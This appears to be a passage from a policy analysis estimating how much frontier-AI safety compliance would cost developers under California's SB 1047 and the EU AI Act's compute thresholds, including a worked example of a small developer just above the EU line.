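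In the high case, the first two columns set a yearly cost for a developer that releases two models against the cost of one training run, $100 million or $500 million. The added cost per model is $35.9 million, or about 7% of a $500 million run. The high case makes little sense for a $100 million run, because it assumes that the developer spends $10 million on computing for evaluations, a tenth of the training cost, and enough on security to employ 151 people. A company with runs of that size would probably be nearer the middle case, which adds $5.75 million per model, or 5.75%.

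For the low estimates, the choice of training budget makes little difference. A cost of $0.2 million is at most 0.2% of the training budget of any model that SB 1047 would have covered, and $1.5 million is at most 1.5%. At $15 million, whether the burden looks small or large depends on the budget, since the share ranges from 0.3% to 15%. People who disagree about the burden could therefore resolve much of their dispute by agreeing on whether the true cost is closer to $1.5 million or $15 million.

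The table also uses the same cost for every developer, though a bigger model needs more testing. Suppose compliance costs $1.5 million for a $100 million training budget and doubles with every tenfold increase in the budget. For a $5 billion budget it would cost about $4.9 million, so its share of the budget would still fall from 1.5% to about 0.1%.

### A price floor in California and none in Europe

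SB 1047's $100 million threshold would have capped any fixed compliance cost as a share of a new covered model's computing bill. If complying cost $1.5 million, it would have added at most 1.5% to that bill, however cheap computing became.

The maximum percentage is higher for a company that owns its chips, because SB 1047 measured its threshold in cloud prices. If the company's amortised cost was half the cloud price, as Cottier and colleagues found on average, a model at the threshold would have cost it about $50 million, and $1.5 million would be 3% of that.

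The limit was weaker for companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model, because they counted as developers once they spent $10 million on computing. In principle, $1.5 million could be 15% of that cost. But they also had to use at least 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost more than $10 million at recent prices.

Denain and Wu used a simple formula to turn operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

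Chip speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. The 3,600 turns seconds into hours. They assumed an Nvidia H800 chip, with a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, utilisation of 15% to 35%, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Applied to the thresholds in the two laws, the formula gives these costs:

| Operations | What the line is for | Computing cost |
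|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | EU upper tier | $12 million to $56 million |
| 3 × 10^25 | SB 1047, fine-tuning | $36 million to $169 million |
| 10^26 | SB 1047, new models | $120 million to $562 million |

At these prices, a company that fine-tuned enough to become a developer would have spent at least $36 million, so $1.5 million would be at most 4% of that. A new model trained with more than 10^26 operations would also have passed the $100 million threshold, though the cheapest would have passed it only narrowly. But developers can get more operations out of a chip by using less precise arithmetic, as MiniMax did for one model. That raises the H800's top speed by about half and lowers the cost of the cheapest run of 10^26 operations to about $79 million, so its developer would have had no obligations under SB 1047.

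Falling prices would gradually have taken more such models outside the bill's scope. A run of 10^26 operations in the middle of the range, with 25% utilisation and chips at $2.25 an hour, costs about $250 million. If chips keep improving at the rate Cottier and colleagues assumed, the same run will cost less than $100 million after about three years.

Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed this in June 2024 but saw it as a possible gap in the bill, because the regulator could change only the number of operations. They wrote that if models trained with 10^26 operations became cheap and also proved dangerous, the legislature might have to change the dollar threshold. The threshold that kept costs bearable for developers could therefore have let some risky models fall outside the law.

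The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations has no dollar minimum, so as computing gets cheaper, a fixed compliance cost becomes a larger share of the cost of training a model at the threshold. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute thresholds partly because compute tracks cost, which lets regulators focus on the richest developers. They also warned that as prices fell and training methods improved, more companies with fewer resources would cross any fixed threshold and find the requirements increasingly burdensome.

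They proposed to keep updating the threshold and saw reasons to move it in either direction. If models just above it turn out to pose little risk, regulators should raise it. But better training methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, which is a reason to lower it. Lowering it would cover still smaller developers. Unlike SB 1047, a rule that counts only operations cannot cover a more capable model without also covering every cheap model trained with the same number of operations.

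The EU also counts computing used outside the main training run. Heim and Koessler quote a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, that includes the computing used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. In 2024 they expected this to change little, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much computing as the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. But a company that generates a lot of synthetic data could pass 10^25 operations with a smaller final run than it expected.

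Frontier models are getting more expensive to train, so a fixed compliance cost of $1.5 million falls from 3.8% of GPT-4's $40 million training cost to 0.3% of Grok 4's $490 million. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is getting cheaper, so for a company that trains one every year, the same $1.5 million is a growing share of the training budget.

### A small developer just above the EU line

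A hypothetical company that trains one model a year on rented chips, using just over 10^25 operations, would need about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the run would cost $25 million.

This is a realistic size for a smaller developer. MiniMax spent about $32 million on all its final runs in a year and Z.ai about $27 million, based on the figures in Denain and Wu. Either could have afforded one such run a year if it had trained little else.

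The Future Society estimated that compliance for a model trained with 10^25 operations would cost about €981,000 ($1.06 million), or 0.42% of the investment. For the hypothetical company, the share is 4.2%, though it could range from 1.9% to 8.8% depending on how much the company pays to rent chips and how well it uses them. The Future Society's share is lower because its memo used an investment of about $253 million, which included the full price of the chips and half of OpenAI's payroll. A small company that rents its chips has neither expense.

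If a small company also has no testing team, which the memo took for granted, nearly everything it spends on the new duties is an incremental cost. The low bottom-up case gives a rough idea of the bill if the company has to start from nothing. Without the yearly compliance audit, which the EU does not require, and with only one model, it comes to:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Five evaluators, working all year | $2.3 million |
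| Computing for evaluations | $0.1 million |
| Outside evaluators | $0.25 million |
| One legal and reporting employee | $0.46 million |
| Total without security | $3.1 million |
| Security for the model's weights | $5 million |
| Total | $8.1 million |

The $3.1 million is 12% of the cost of the training run, and the full $8.1 million is 32%. A company that planned to publish its weights would need much less security, so its total would be much closer to $3.1 million.

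Compliance costs are a smaller share of the company's whole research budget than of the training run. If the company spent $141 million a year on research computing, as MiniMax did, compliance costs of $3.1 million and $8.1 million would be 2.2% and 5.8% of that budget. If it spent $216 million, as Z.ai did, they would be 1.5% and 3.8%. These shares are the most relevant for a company with an active research programme. A company that copies published methods and runs few experiments of its own has a smaller research budget, so its share would be closer to the 12% to 32% calculated for the run alone.

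If the price of computing falls by 28% a year, the $25 million run will cost $13 million after two years and $5 million after five. The $3.1 million compliance cost would then rise from 12% of the run's price to 24% and eventually 62%. The invented company would be no worse off, since it would pay less to train the same model and the same for compliance. But companies with $5 million budgets, which are far too small today to reach the upper tier, could reach it after five years. Unless the Commission moved the tier's threshold, they would face rules that lawmakers wrote with "a handful" of large developers in mind.

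However, a company whose training run would only just exceed 10^25 operations can cut it by a few per cent, stay below the threshold and avoid the upper-tier duties, probably with little loss of quality. It would do this whenever the lost quality was worth less than the $3.1 million or $8.1 million it saved, so the law costs it at most the value of that lost quality.

Developers that need well over 10^25 operations to compete cannot easily avoid the EU's upper tier. One that used 2 × 10^25 would have to halve its training compute to do so. A run of that size costs about $51 million at the same prices. If the developer's compliance costs were the same as the smaller company's, they would equal 6% of the cost of the run without security and 16% with it. SB 1047 would have cost this developer nothing, because its run was a fifth of the bill's compute threshold and about half its cost threshold.
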